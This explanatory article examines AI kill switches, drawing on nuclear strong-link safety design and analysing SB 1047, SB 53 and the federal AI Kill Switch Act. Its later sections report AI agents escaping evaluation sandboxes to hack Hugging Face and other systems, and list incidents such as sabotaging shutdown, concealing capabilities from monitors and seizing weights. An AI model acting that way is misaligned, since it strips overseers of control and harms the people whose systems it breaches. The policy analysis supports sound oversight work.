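# Mandated shutdown capability and data-center kill switches for frontier AI models

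## What would be shut down, and what a strong link guarantees

An AI kill switch is any means of stopping an AI system in an emergency, whether through software, the electricity supply or a function built into the chips. Since 2024, lawmakers in California, Washington and London have proposed requiring developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models), or the data centers that run them, to keep a kill switch ready. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, called the result of using one a "full shutdown". One emergency behind these proposals is loss of control, when human oversight no longer constrains an autonomous AI system.

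In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Hall asked several researchers what such a device would consist of. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, first described a factory, where one big switch stops every machine. He said that for AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality."

Nuclear weapons offer a demanding standard for that aspiration. Since the 1970s, American weapons have carried a device called a strong link, which blocks the energy needed for arming, even in an accident, until it receives one particular signal. It works without anyone monitoring it. Whether an AI kill switch could give a comparable guarantee depends on how each machine is built, and first on what there is to switch off.

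### Where a frontier model physically is

A trained model is a long list of numbers, its weights, which a computer multiplies and adds in a fixed order to turn an input into an output. The weights are stored in ordinary files. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes and fits on one portable drive. The files do nothing until somebody loads them into the memory of enough chips and runs the model. Anyone who can read the files can also copy them.

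Developers usually train a model's weights on a single cluster of tens of thousands of specialized chips or more, connected tightly enough to work as one machine for weeks or months. Hardware fails often at that scale, so the training software saves the weights to disk at intervals. An operator who halts a training run therefore loses only the work since the last save. The saved copy remains, and late in a run it may already be a capable model.

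Inference means running a trained model to produce output, and each copy needs far less hardware than training does. One server, or a small group of them, can hold the full weights and answer many users at once. A developer with a popular product runs many copies across many sites, often in data centers owned by cloud companies, and routing software sends each request to a copy with spare capacity. If one site goes offline, the others take over its traffic. Engineers designed this redundancy for ordinary outages, but it would keep the model available just as well during a partial shutdown.

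Most users have no access to a model's weights. They use the model through a hosted service, such as an app, which sends their requests to the provider's servers and returns the answers. The provider can therefore control their access to the model. It loses that control once the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them.

### Places where a stop can act

A stop can act at six places, and each leaves something different behind.

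| Where the stop acts | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The user's account | The provider turns away one customer's requests | The model goes on serving everyone else |
| The running job | An operator ends a training run or a copy in service | The weights stay on disk, and the chips can start again |
| The stored weights | The holder deletes the file, or destroys the key that decrypts it | Copies elsewhere still work, and so does a copy already loaded into memory |
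| The chip | Circuitry on the chip halts or limits computation | The weights can run on chips that lack the function |
| The building's power | The operator or the utility cuts the supply | The weights survive on disk, and other sites run on |
| The network | The operator disconnects the site | The machines still compute, but nothing passes in or out |

Only deletion removes the model itself, and only if every copy is deleted. Everything else in the table interrupts a use of the model that someone can later resume.

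Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that cutting the servers' power or network connection may be enough to shut down a system at a single known site, and that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial". He called doing the same on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do". His other suggestions, which use cryptography and cybersecurity practices to contain a system, require the defenders to know where it is running.

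Nitzberg proposed a different kind of switch, in which each data-center chip would operate only if it received a message from the authorities every minute. Kill switches are usually pictured as stop commands, which leave the system running if they get lost. Under Nitzberg's proposal, a lost message would stop the chip. Engineers say that a control of this sort fails closed, because a breakdown of the control also stops the thing it controls.

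### Capability, authority and duty

People discussing a "kill switch" tend to conflate capability, authority and duty. Capability is the technical means to halt the system. Authority is the right to order the halt, which might belong to a company's executives, a regulator, a court or nobody in particular. Duty is an obligation to order it when some condition holds.

The capability to shut down a model, the authority to order it and the duty to decide whether to do it can easily exist separately. A government may have authority over a company but lack the capability if the model runs on servers abroad. An engineer may be able to end every running copy from a terminal but have no authority to do so. A company may have both the capability and the authority but no duty to make a decision. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, which Hall reported as still in committee in mid-September 2026, would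 require developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. That kind of requirement does not settle when anyone must use this ability.

Vermeer doubts that companies would use even a working switch, because shutting a system down costs money and weakens their competitive position. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, says companies have to decide in advance how they will respond when something goes wrong, and that the hardware will not be enough without those policies. Nitzberg says the people involved may have to judge whether an emergency is real before they have all the information. Better engineering of the stop command would not resolve any of these objections.

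### How weapon designers stopped relying on switches

Nuclear weapon designers must ensure that a weapon always works when the proper authority orders its use and never goes off otherwise.

The second half of that demand was easy to meet in the early designs. Crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it shortly before use, sometimes in flight. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) calls this the ultimate in detonation safety, because there was no weapon until assembly. Plummer and Greenwood were engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, the US government laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of the weapons. But crews had less and less time for assembly as the Cold War went on, and in the late 1950s designers moved to sealed weapons, which had the nuclear material already inside and depended on switches for safety.

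Many of those switches ran on small motors that turned when they received 28 volts from the aircraft, which a damaged cable could also supply. Others responded to the acceleration or air pressure of an intentional drop, which a bomb also undergoes when it falls from a broken aircraft. On January 24, 1961, a B-52 carrying two bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. According to a colleague's later account, which the Sandia engineer Weaver recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and the fourth, a low-voltage switch set to "safe", kept the firing signal from the explosives.

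Between 1969 and 1972, Sandia's engineers tested plastics for encasing circuit boards and were alarmed by the results. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an internal history by the manager who led the work, reports that all the plastics they tested could char and let current pass between circuits, within a certain range of temperature and time. Analysts of the period had assumed that a fire would tend to disarm a weapon, since solder would melt and break the circuits. Plummer and Greenwood describe this mistake as expecting the accident to make a safety device out of charred insulation and melted solder.

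Stevens had also seen analysts claim accident probabilities so small that no data could support them. His group stopped asking how a weapon would behave in a fire and asked instead whether they could build one that would behave as they had predicted. By mid-1969 they had outlined a design with three parts.

The exclusion region is a sealed part of the weapon that holds components necessary for a nuclear detonation. A barrier around it keeps out electrical energy. A barrier that never let energy through would make the weapon perfectly safe but unusable, so it needs a gate that can admit energy.

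The strong link is that gate, a mechanical switch that forms part of the barrier. It opens only when it receives a set pattern of pulses, called the unique signal, which is often 24 steps long. In most designs, a single wrong step locks the switch, and no further input can unlock it. According to Weaver, the weapon does not contain the pattern until the crew of the aircraft or missile deliberately arms it. A 24-step signal with two possible pulses at each step has about 16.8 million possible patterns. That number alone would give poor protection because electrical faults do not produce all patterns with equal likelihood, so designers pick patterns that natural sources are unlikely to produce.

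The weak link is a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails early in an accident. Designers often use the capacitor that stores the energy for firing the detonators, and they make it from materials that melt at a low temperature.

### One weapon in a fuel fire

In *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, Wolfgang (2012) describes what happens to a simplified warhead in a transport accident that brings down a power line and then ignites the vehicle's fuel.

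Before the crash, three switches in a row separate outside energy from the firing circuits: an ordinary internal safety switch and two strong links. Each has at most one chance in a thousand of opening when it should not. The crash wrecks the ordinary switch, and Wolfgang assumes that it no longer blocks anything. The live power line now touches the weapon, but the barrier and the strong links stop its current because commercial power, however strong, does not resemble the unique signal. With both strong links working, the chance that both open when they should not is at most one in a million.

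Then the fuel burns. Wires outside the barrier char and touch, and stray voltage may appear anywhere, which the design allows for. The capacitor, which is the weak link, melts and makes a nuclear detonation impossible. As the fire continues, the strong links also soften and become unreliable. Current may then get through the barrier, but without the capacitor it can't set off a nuclear detonation. Wolfgang calls this the thermal race and compares it to a steel combination lock and an ice cream bar in the same fire. In every weapon, the weak link has to fail before the strong links do. Protection then passes from the strong links to the weak link during the accident without anyone having to notice or decide anything.

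The guarantee covers only nuclear detonation. An accident can still burn or set off the conventional explosive and scatter radioactive material, as crashes did at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. The weapon is also unusable after its weak link has prevented a nuclear detonation.

### Where "one in a million" comes from

The figure goes back to a letter of March 14, 1968, from Carl Walske, chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, which linked the Defense Department to the Atomic Energy Commission. The letter, as Wolfgang reproduces it, limits the probability of premature nuclear detonation before the weapon receives its prearm signal. That probability must not exceed 1 in 10⁹ per weapon lifetime in normal storage and operation, or 1 in 10⁶ per exposure or accident in abnormal environments, which include crashes and fires.

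The words "per accident" mattered because earlier requirements had often said one in a million without saying per what. According to Stevens, Walske was troubled that the figure could be read as a risk per weapon. Across a stockpile of about 10,000, that would mean a one-in-100 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, which no official could defend. Sandia's designers had meant a one-in-a-million chance once an accident had already happened. So the letter kept that number for accidents and set a stricter one for normal conditions, which comes to one in 100,000 across 10,000 weapons. Both limits still apply to current designs under the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved on August 5, 2026.

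Nobody has measured a probability that small. Wolfgang notes that directly testing a one-in-a-million part would use up tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the weapons need. There have also been too few accidents to confirm the figure. The United States counts 32 nuclear weapon accidents from 1950 to 1980, none with a nuclear detonation. Even if every accident had been a valid test, the record would rule out only a detonation rate above roughly 9 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The claim rests on component tests, computer models, known melting points and multiplying the one-in-a-thousand failure probabilities of two separate devices.

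That multiplication is valid, Weaver stresses, only if the devices fail independently. In what engineers call a common-cause failure, one event disables several safeguards that were counted as independent. If one accident in 10,000 disabled both strong links and left the weak link intact, the real figure would be about one in 10,000, a hundred times worse than the rule allows. Plummer and Greenwood describe a related flaw in the first generation of hardware. The capacitor did not always sit close to the strong links, so a local hot spot could defeat a strong link before the capacitor had failed.

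The fix also spread slowly. Sandia National Laboratories identifies the B61-5 bomb of 1977 as the first weapon with the new design, and by 1990 only half the stockpile had it. Retrofits were expensive, and people had long worried that any added safety feature might stop a weapon from working when ordered to. The Department of Energy concedes in its order that the word "prevent" implies an absolute assurance that nobody can give.

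### Four tests for a kill switch

The comparison is limited because the one-in-a-million figure covers only accidents, which don't adapt to defeat a safeguard. The Department of Energy handles deliberate misuse of weapons under separate standards that combine physical security, personnel checks and technical features, and the order's public text gives no such figure for them. An AI system that has escaped oversight might try to defeat its safeguards, as an intruder would. A kill switch that fell short of a strong link against accidents would offer weak protection against such a system. Four questions about strong links in nuclear weapons also apply to kill switches in AI data centers.

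1. Is the safe state the default? A strong link blocks energy until the right signal arrives, and damage is supposed to leave it blocked. For an AI system, the thing to find out is what happens when the signal never comes or the switch itself breaks.

2. Does safety rest on physics or on someone acting? Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, requires a design that is safe whatever the accident, including one that no designer foresaw, and bases it on properties such as melting temperature. The Department of Energy ranks protective measures in the same spirit. It prefers removing the hazard to engineering around it, passive engineering to active, and any engineering to administrative rules. An instruction that tells an on-call engineer to press a button is an administrative rule.

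3. Is the device independent of what it controls? A strong link has its own mechanism, and the pattern that opens it comes from outside the weapon, so a fault in the weapon's electronics is very unlikely to supply it. An AI stop would need similar separation from the model and from whatever event made the model dangerous. Software that the model can rewrite does not have it.

4. Does it cover every path? Donnell insists on protection against bypass routes as well as the intended one. Designers learned this from the detonator cables, which have to leave the firing unit and pass through the barrier around the nuclear explosive. A severe accident could expose them and let energy in past the strong links, so the next generation put a strong link at the detonator itself. With AI the paths include every copy of the weights and every site able to run them, and a flawless switch at nine sites out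 of ten leaves the model running at the tenth.

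## California's SB 1047 and its full-shutdown clause

SB 1047 was the first bill with a shutdown mandate for AI models to pass a legislature. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced it on February 7, 2024, both houses had passed it by August 29, and the governor vetoed it a month later. Its drafters had to decide which copies of a model a developer must be able to stop, a question that any such mandate raises, and they rewrote their answer three times in under seven months.

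### Which models the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applies to "covered models." Until 2027, a new model is covered if its training uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that computing costs more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means adjusting its weights by exposing it to additional data, creates a new covered model if it uses at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and costs more than $10 million. Whoever does the fine-tuning becomes the new model's developer and takes on the associated duties. From 2027, a state agency would set the operation counts by regulation, while the dollar amounts would stay in the statute and rise with inflation.

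The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for a hearing on June 18, 2024, estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed to meet these thresholds. The shutdown duty would therefore have applied first to the next generation of models.

### The duty to be able to stop

A developer must "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it begins to train a covered model. Full shutdown means that three things cease:

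1. the training of a covered model;
2. the operation of a covered model that a developer controls;
3. the operation of all covered model derivatives that a developer controls.

Derivatives include unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies altered by means other than fine-tuning. They also include copies whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations but cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this wording oddly leaves out cheaper fine-tuning, which is far more common. Most cheaply fine-tuned copies would probably still have counted as derivatives, because models in commercial service are nearly always combined with other software.

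The shutdown capability has to exist before training starts because it must be able to stop a training run. The bill doesn't define "promptly" in minutes or hours, and it doesn't require the developer to rehearse a shutdown. Starting in 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each year whether the developer was meeting all its safety duties, and could presumably have asked for a demonstration. The definition of a full shutdown covers only training and operation, so a developer could comply fully and still keep the model's weights on disk.

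The clause requires developers to be able to shut a model down, but when they must do so depends on the safety and security protocol that each developer must write before training. The protocol has to describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown. The bill sets no minimum list of conditions, but it requires developers to follow their protocols and make senior staff responsible for compliance. A developer would therefore have broken the law by keeping a model running after a condition in its protocol arose. Naming only remote conditions would have made a developer harder to fault, although a court judging whether it had taken reasonable care could have compared its protocol with those of similar developers. Outsiders might not have known which conditions a developer had named, because developers had to publish their protocols but could redact them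 to protect public safety or trade secrets. Only the attorney general had a right to the full text on request.

Another provision, which did not mention shutdown, would have barred developers from offering a covered model to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A company that discovered such a risk after release would arguably have had to withdraw the model, regardless of the shutdown conditions it had set for itself.

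The bill also addresses the harm a shutdown can cause. A developer enacting a full shutdown must take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety in the state. A hospital network that had built the model into its daily work would be an obvious example. The bill doesn't specify how to weigh harm to the hospital against the danger that prompted the shutdown. The duty also applies at the moment of shutdown, when there is least time to think, and the bill doesn't require developers to find out beforehand which customers could not do without the model. A weapon's strong link doesn't raise this problem, because keeping the weapon inert in an accident harms nobody.

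The bill left enforcement mainly to the attorney general. For violations from 2026 on, a developer could face a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A court could have ordered a developer without a shutdown switch to build one, but the developer probably would not have faced these penalties unless the violation led to such harm or an imminent threat.

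### How the definition narrowed

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was much broader. It defined full shutdown to mean that a covered model ceased to operate, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer and storage device in the custody, control or possession of "a person", which meant any individual, company or other nongovernmental group. Taken literally, this required a developer to be able to stop copies on strangers' machines. "A person" could also be read to mean only the developer, but the staff analysis for the bill's first hearing did not adopt that reading. That analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), called the requirement a "kill switch" and described it as the ability to stop the model, with all its copies and derivatives, on all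 computers and storage devices.

The early drafts exempted a developer from the duty if it determined that it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability in its model, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. The April 16 draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) renamed this determination a "limited duty exemption" and did not change the definition of full shutdown.

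That definition alarmed people who publish model weights, since they cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded. By June 5 the drafters had replaced "a person" with the original developer and anyone operating a large computing cluster. They had also added an exception for models that users had obtained under a license granted automatically and without separate negotiation, which is how most published weights circulate. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, objected that the exception was both needlessly hard to interpret and insufficient.

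The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the clause in its June 18 amendments, which introduced the three-part list, mentioned training for the first time, and limited the item on derivatives to those "controlled by a developer". Because an unmodified copy counts as a derivative, that limit already released developers from any duty over downloaded copies. Committee staff explained that developers could now build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model rather than the model itself. They assured open-source users that the models they download would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

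The same amendments abolished the limited duty exemption. The Chamber of Commerce had called it a catch-22 because developers had to judge a model's capabilities before there was a trained model to test. The committee agreed that this judgment was confusing, and saw little sense in exempting some of the models that the bill presumed to be risky. After the June amendments, the shutdown clause therefore applied to a larger share of models, but to fewer copies of each.

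The full-shutdown clause changed in three more ways before the final vote. The June text defined full shutdown as the cessation of "any" of the listed items, so a switch that halted only training might have satisfied the duty. The final text changed "any" to "all". It also applied the phrase "controlled by a developer" to the covered model itself as well as to its derivatives, and added the sentence about critical infrastructure.

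The February draft also let a court order the full shutdown of a model, and the deletion of the model and its weights after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final bill omits both orders and leaves judges with injunctions and any other relief they consider appropriate. A judge might still have ordered a shutdown on that basis.

### The duty on operators of computing clusters

News coverage dwelt on the developer's switch. Section 22604 of the bill creates a second one and gives it to whoever runs the machines.

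The section applies to computing clusters, which the bill defines as sets of machines that are linked by a data-center network faster than 100 gigabits per second, can be used to train AI, and have a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the usual training chip in 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of them to meet the threshold. Running at its theoretical maximum, that cluster would complete 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum, so a month is more realistic.

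The duties begin when a customer uses enough computing resources to train a covered model. The operator must then record the customer's identity, payment method and purpose, assess whether the customer intends to train a covered model, and keep the records for seven years. The operator must also be able to promptly shut down any resources being used to train or operate models under that customer's control. Because this requirement applies to "models" rather than "covered models", it extends to everything the customer trains or runs on the operator's machines.

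This duty also changed between drafts. The February version required operators to have the capability "in the event of an emergency" but did not specify what it would shut down. The final version specified the resources and no longer mentioned an emergency. Operators, unlike developers, did not have to write down when they would use the switch, and the bill gave nobody express authority to order them to use it. Their penalties were also on a different scale from those for developers, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a cap of $10 million for related violations.

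Even so, this is the bill's only requirement that someone other than the developer hold a shutdown switch. The strong link was trustworthy partly because it was independent of what it controlled. A cloud company has some of that independence, since it has its own staff, its own access to the hardware and less of a stake in the model's success. But it might not be willing to act against one of its largest customers. The arrangement also disappears when a developer trains on machines it owns, as several of the largest do for at least part of their work, because there is no customer and the same company holds both switches.

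### A worked example

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, using a rented cluster large enough to meet the bill's definition. It serves the finished model to the public from the same cluster. It also licenses a copy to a bank under a negotiated contract, and the bank runs it on its own servers. The company publishes the weights under a standard license, and a university downloads them. A thief later copies an unreleased internal version.

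The table shows what the developer had to be able to stop under three versions of the definition, taking the February wording literally and assuming the model did not qualify for the early exemption.

| Copy | February 7 draft | June 5 draft | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training run | Not named | Not named | Yes |
| Copies the company serves to the public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The bank's licensed copy | Yes | No, on the bank's own servers | Only if the company still controls it |
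| The university's download | Yes | No | No |
| The stolen copy | Yes | No, on the thief's own machines | No |

The bank's copy is the hardest to classify because the bill does not define control. The company would clearly have some control if it hosted the copy for the bank, or if the software stopped working without the company's regular approval. If the bank only has the files, the company may have a contractual right to tell the bank to stop using them, but no means of stopping it. A court would have had to decide whether such a right amounts to control, and a developer wanting to avoid the duty would have had a reason to hand over the files and keep no technical control over them.

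Under SB 1047, a developer that published a model's weights would not have had to be able to shut down copies run by others, such as the university's, but it would still have had to be able to shut down the copies it ran itself. The bill relied on checks before release: the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, take reasonable care over safeguards, and refrain from publishing if the risk was unreasonable. Much of the case against a shutdown law is that it may not be worth having if it leaves out published weights.

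The stolen copy is more awkward for the bill's supporters. The bill requires a developer to report theft or "escape of the model weights" to the attorney general within 72 hours if the incident demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm. However, its definition of full shutdown excludes copies outside the developer's control, so the shutdown duty covers a model that misbehaves on the developer's own machines but not one that has been stolen or has escaped. The February wording did cover a copy on a thief's computer, but that requirement could not have been met in practice.

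The cluster operator's duty fills some of these gaps. In the example, the operator must be able to cut off the company's training run. It must also be able to cut off the copies the company serves to the public, as long as the company keeps using training-scale resources. The operator would have the same duty toward a thief who rented that much computing power. But a thief who only runs the finished model on a few rented servers would never trigger the section, so neither switch would reach the stolen copy.

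The bill also exempted products and services from the developer's duties, including the shutdown duty, to the extent that those duties would strictly conflict with the terms of a federal contract. A federal agency could in principle have negotiated a contract that barred a developer from shutting down its model.

### The vote and the veto

The bill met little resistance in the Senate. Plural Policy, a website that tracks state legislation, lists committee votes of 9–0 and 11–0 in April 2024, and the full Senate approved the bill 32 to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on August 28, by 49 to 15 according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), and the Senate gave its final approval the next day. Elon Musk had supported the bill, while Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, had warned that it would harm innovation.

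Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, objecting mainly to its thresholds. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted any framework to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

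Newsom's veto message does not mention the shutdown clause, either for developers or for cluster operators, although press reports of the veto did. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) said that companies would have had to be able to turn off models they "directly control". His silence is only weak evidence of whether he objected to the clause. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, which might suggest that he did not object to a shutdown plan as such. But his complaint about false security would apply to the clause as much as to the rest of the bill, because models below the thresholds would not have needed a shutdown capability. The veto therefore does not show whether a governor would accept a shutdown mandate on its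 own.

### What survived in SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It does not require the ability to shut a model down, and it has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty on cluster operators.

The new law keeps the figure of 10²⁶ operations but replaces most of SB 1047's commands with disclosure requirements. It places the most extensive duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, including loss of control of a model that results in death or injury. A company could meet that requirement by describing how and when it would shut a model down, which it would then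 be legally bound to follow, or by describing some other response.

A developer generally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority. Neither deadline requires the developer to stop the model in the meantime.

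## The shutdown proposals of 2026 in the United States and Britain

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill revived the idea of requiring a shutdown capability, less than ten months after California had settled for disclosure in SB 53. SB 1047 had left the decision to shut down mostly with the developer, but the new bill would let a cabinet secretary order it. In London, members of both houses of Parliament were trying to add a similar power to a cybersecurity bill, though they focused on the data centers that run AI models rather than the companies that sell them.

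### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The secretary of homeland security would administer the new section through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure.

The bill applies to a company that operates a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one, and makes the system available to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. Together with its affiliates, the company must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. SB 1047 used the same dollar figure but paired it with a count of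 operations, which this bill drops.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Ted Lieu's office, describes a duty on developers, but the bill's definition doesn't quite match that description. A software company that built somebody else's model into its product could qualify if it earned enough from it, and so could a cloud company that resells access. A start-up with a very capable model but few customers would not qualify. A company that only publishes weights would not qualify either, unless a download counts as a "similar mechanism" to a hosted service. The bill also exempts anyone who offers a system solely for personal, academic or noncommercial use.

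The secretary must update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year afterward. In doing so, the secretary is to consider, among other factors, the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and how a system's weights are made available. A secretary could use that last factor to cover developers of open-weight models.

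### What a covered company must be able to do

CISA would have the same 90 days to write a rule requiring every covered company to maintain the technical capability to:

1. stop inference of its covered system;
2. terminate users' access to it;
3. suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the secretary has identified as risky;
4. shut the system down.

The bill does not define "shut down", so it is hard to tell what the fourth action adds to the first. The bill also does not make clear which copies of a system a company must be able to stop. The first item refers to a system "of such covered entity", which suggests the copies that the company itself runs. But the bill has no equivalent of SB 1047's phrase "controlled by a developer", so a strict regulator might also include a copy that a bank runs under license on its own servers. CISA would have to decide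 whether the requirement covers such copies.

In writing the rule, the secretary must consider graduated measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. A company might slow the system's inference, limit users' access, reduce the chips assigned to it, disable one capability, or suspend the system before shutting it down. It might also move operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version, which would help a customer such as a hospital keep working through a shutdown. The secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

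Lieu's office says the bill would require companies to be able to throttle their systems, but throttling is not among the four mandatory actions. The secretary must only consider the graduated measures, and could comply while leaving them out of the rule. The timetable is also odd, because CISA has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, which puts them three months after the deadline for the mandatory rule.

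The bill never mentions training. All four actions concern a system that already exists and has users, so a company ordered to shut down its current model could probably keep training the next one. SB 1047's full shutdown, by contrast, included stopping training.

The federal bill also puts no duty on data centers or chipmakers, only on the company that sells the model. SB 1047, by contrast, also put a duty on cluster operators. The federal bill would cover a cloud provider only as a seller of AI services, not as the owner of the machines.

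The bill also doesn't require companies to run drills. The government checks compliance after it has issued an order, so a company might first fully test its switch during a real emergency. CISA could perhaps require drills in its rule, since a company can hardly claim to "maintain" a capability it has never tried, but the bill doesn't oblige the agency to do so.

### From incident to order

The secretary's power depends on a "covered incident", which the bill defines as any of the following, outside red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or other structured testing:

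1. sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
2. conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
3. concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
4. a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

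The examples of lost control include a system that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its own safety restrictions, or gains access to its own weights without permission. None of these examples requires a minimum level of harm. Read literally, the fourth item could cover a coding agent that skips a step it was told to perform, and a company would have to report that within 15 days of learning about it.

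Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence and determine that a covered incident "has occurred". A dangerous capability is not on the list of incidents. Lieu's office nevertheless says the secretary could act against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", and that the bill would address a recent case in which the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking capabilities. As written, the bill would have given the secretary no power over those models until one of them had caused a covered incident.

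The order must be proportionate to the incident and may include any of the four actions. The company must then, "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and its operating records, notify users and operators as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The secretary must verify compliance through an audit, remote data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, and report to Congress on the incident and the actions ordered. Preserving the weights helps investigators work out what went wrong, but it also allows the model to be restarted.

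A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the secretary, and the order stays in effect in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to answer, and if no answer comes, the petition is denied. A company that petitioned at the last moment could therefore have its product switched off for a week before the petition was decided. A company can also take its case to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the system.

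The penalties are much heavier than those in California's SB 1047 would have been, and unlike SB 1047's, they do not depend on harm or an imminent threat. A violation could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it violates the provisions on emergency orders. At the higher rate, the penalties would reach $500 million in 25 days, equal to the revenue threshold that brings a company under the law.

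One exception weakens this. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A kill switch that failed during an emergency would have a technical defect in the ordinary sense of the words, so a company that repaired it three weeks later could argue that it had never broken the law.

The bill thus leaves the shutdown switch with the company and gives the secretary the authority to order its use. The secretary "may" issue an order but has no duty to, and the company has no obligation to use the switch on its own initiative. SB 1047, by contrast, would have held a developer to the shutdown conditions in its own protocol.

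### Would the Hugging Face breach have counted?

The sponsors' main example was the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Lieu's office said that an OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment, and hacked into the company. But the bill text on Lieu's website is stamped July 13, 2026, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. This timing may explain why the bill's definitions fit the event so poorly.

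The bill excludes whatever happens in "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation when they broke out of their test environment. A lawyer for OpenAI would argue that the exclusion applies because the episode arose from a test. The secretary's lawyer would answer that it stopped applying once the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as something done in a controlled environment. The bill does not define the other kinds of structured testing it excludes, so a court would have to decide whether the exclusion covers what the agents did after they broke out.

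Even if the exclusion did not apply, the breach would still have to match one of the four kinds of incident. It killed nobody, and $100 million in damage would be hard to show. Loss of control fits best, since the agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended and got around a restriction. But the definition of that category also excludes structured testing, so the company could raise the same objection.

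The secretary would have the better argument. The exclusion sensibly lets a laboratory provoke a model into sabotage in a contained test without filing a report each time, but it makes little sense once the model attacks a stranger's computers. The doubt extends beyond one case, since ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that four versions of Anthropic's Claude had also breached outside systems in incidents that began in evaluations. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that limits the exclusion to events that remain inside the test environment.

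### Other American measures

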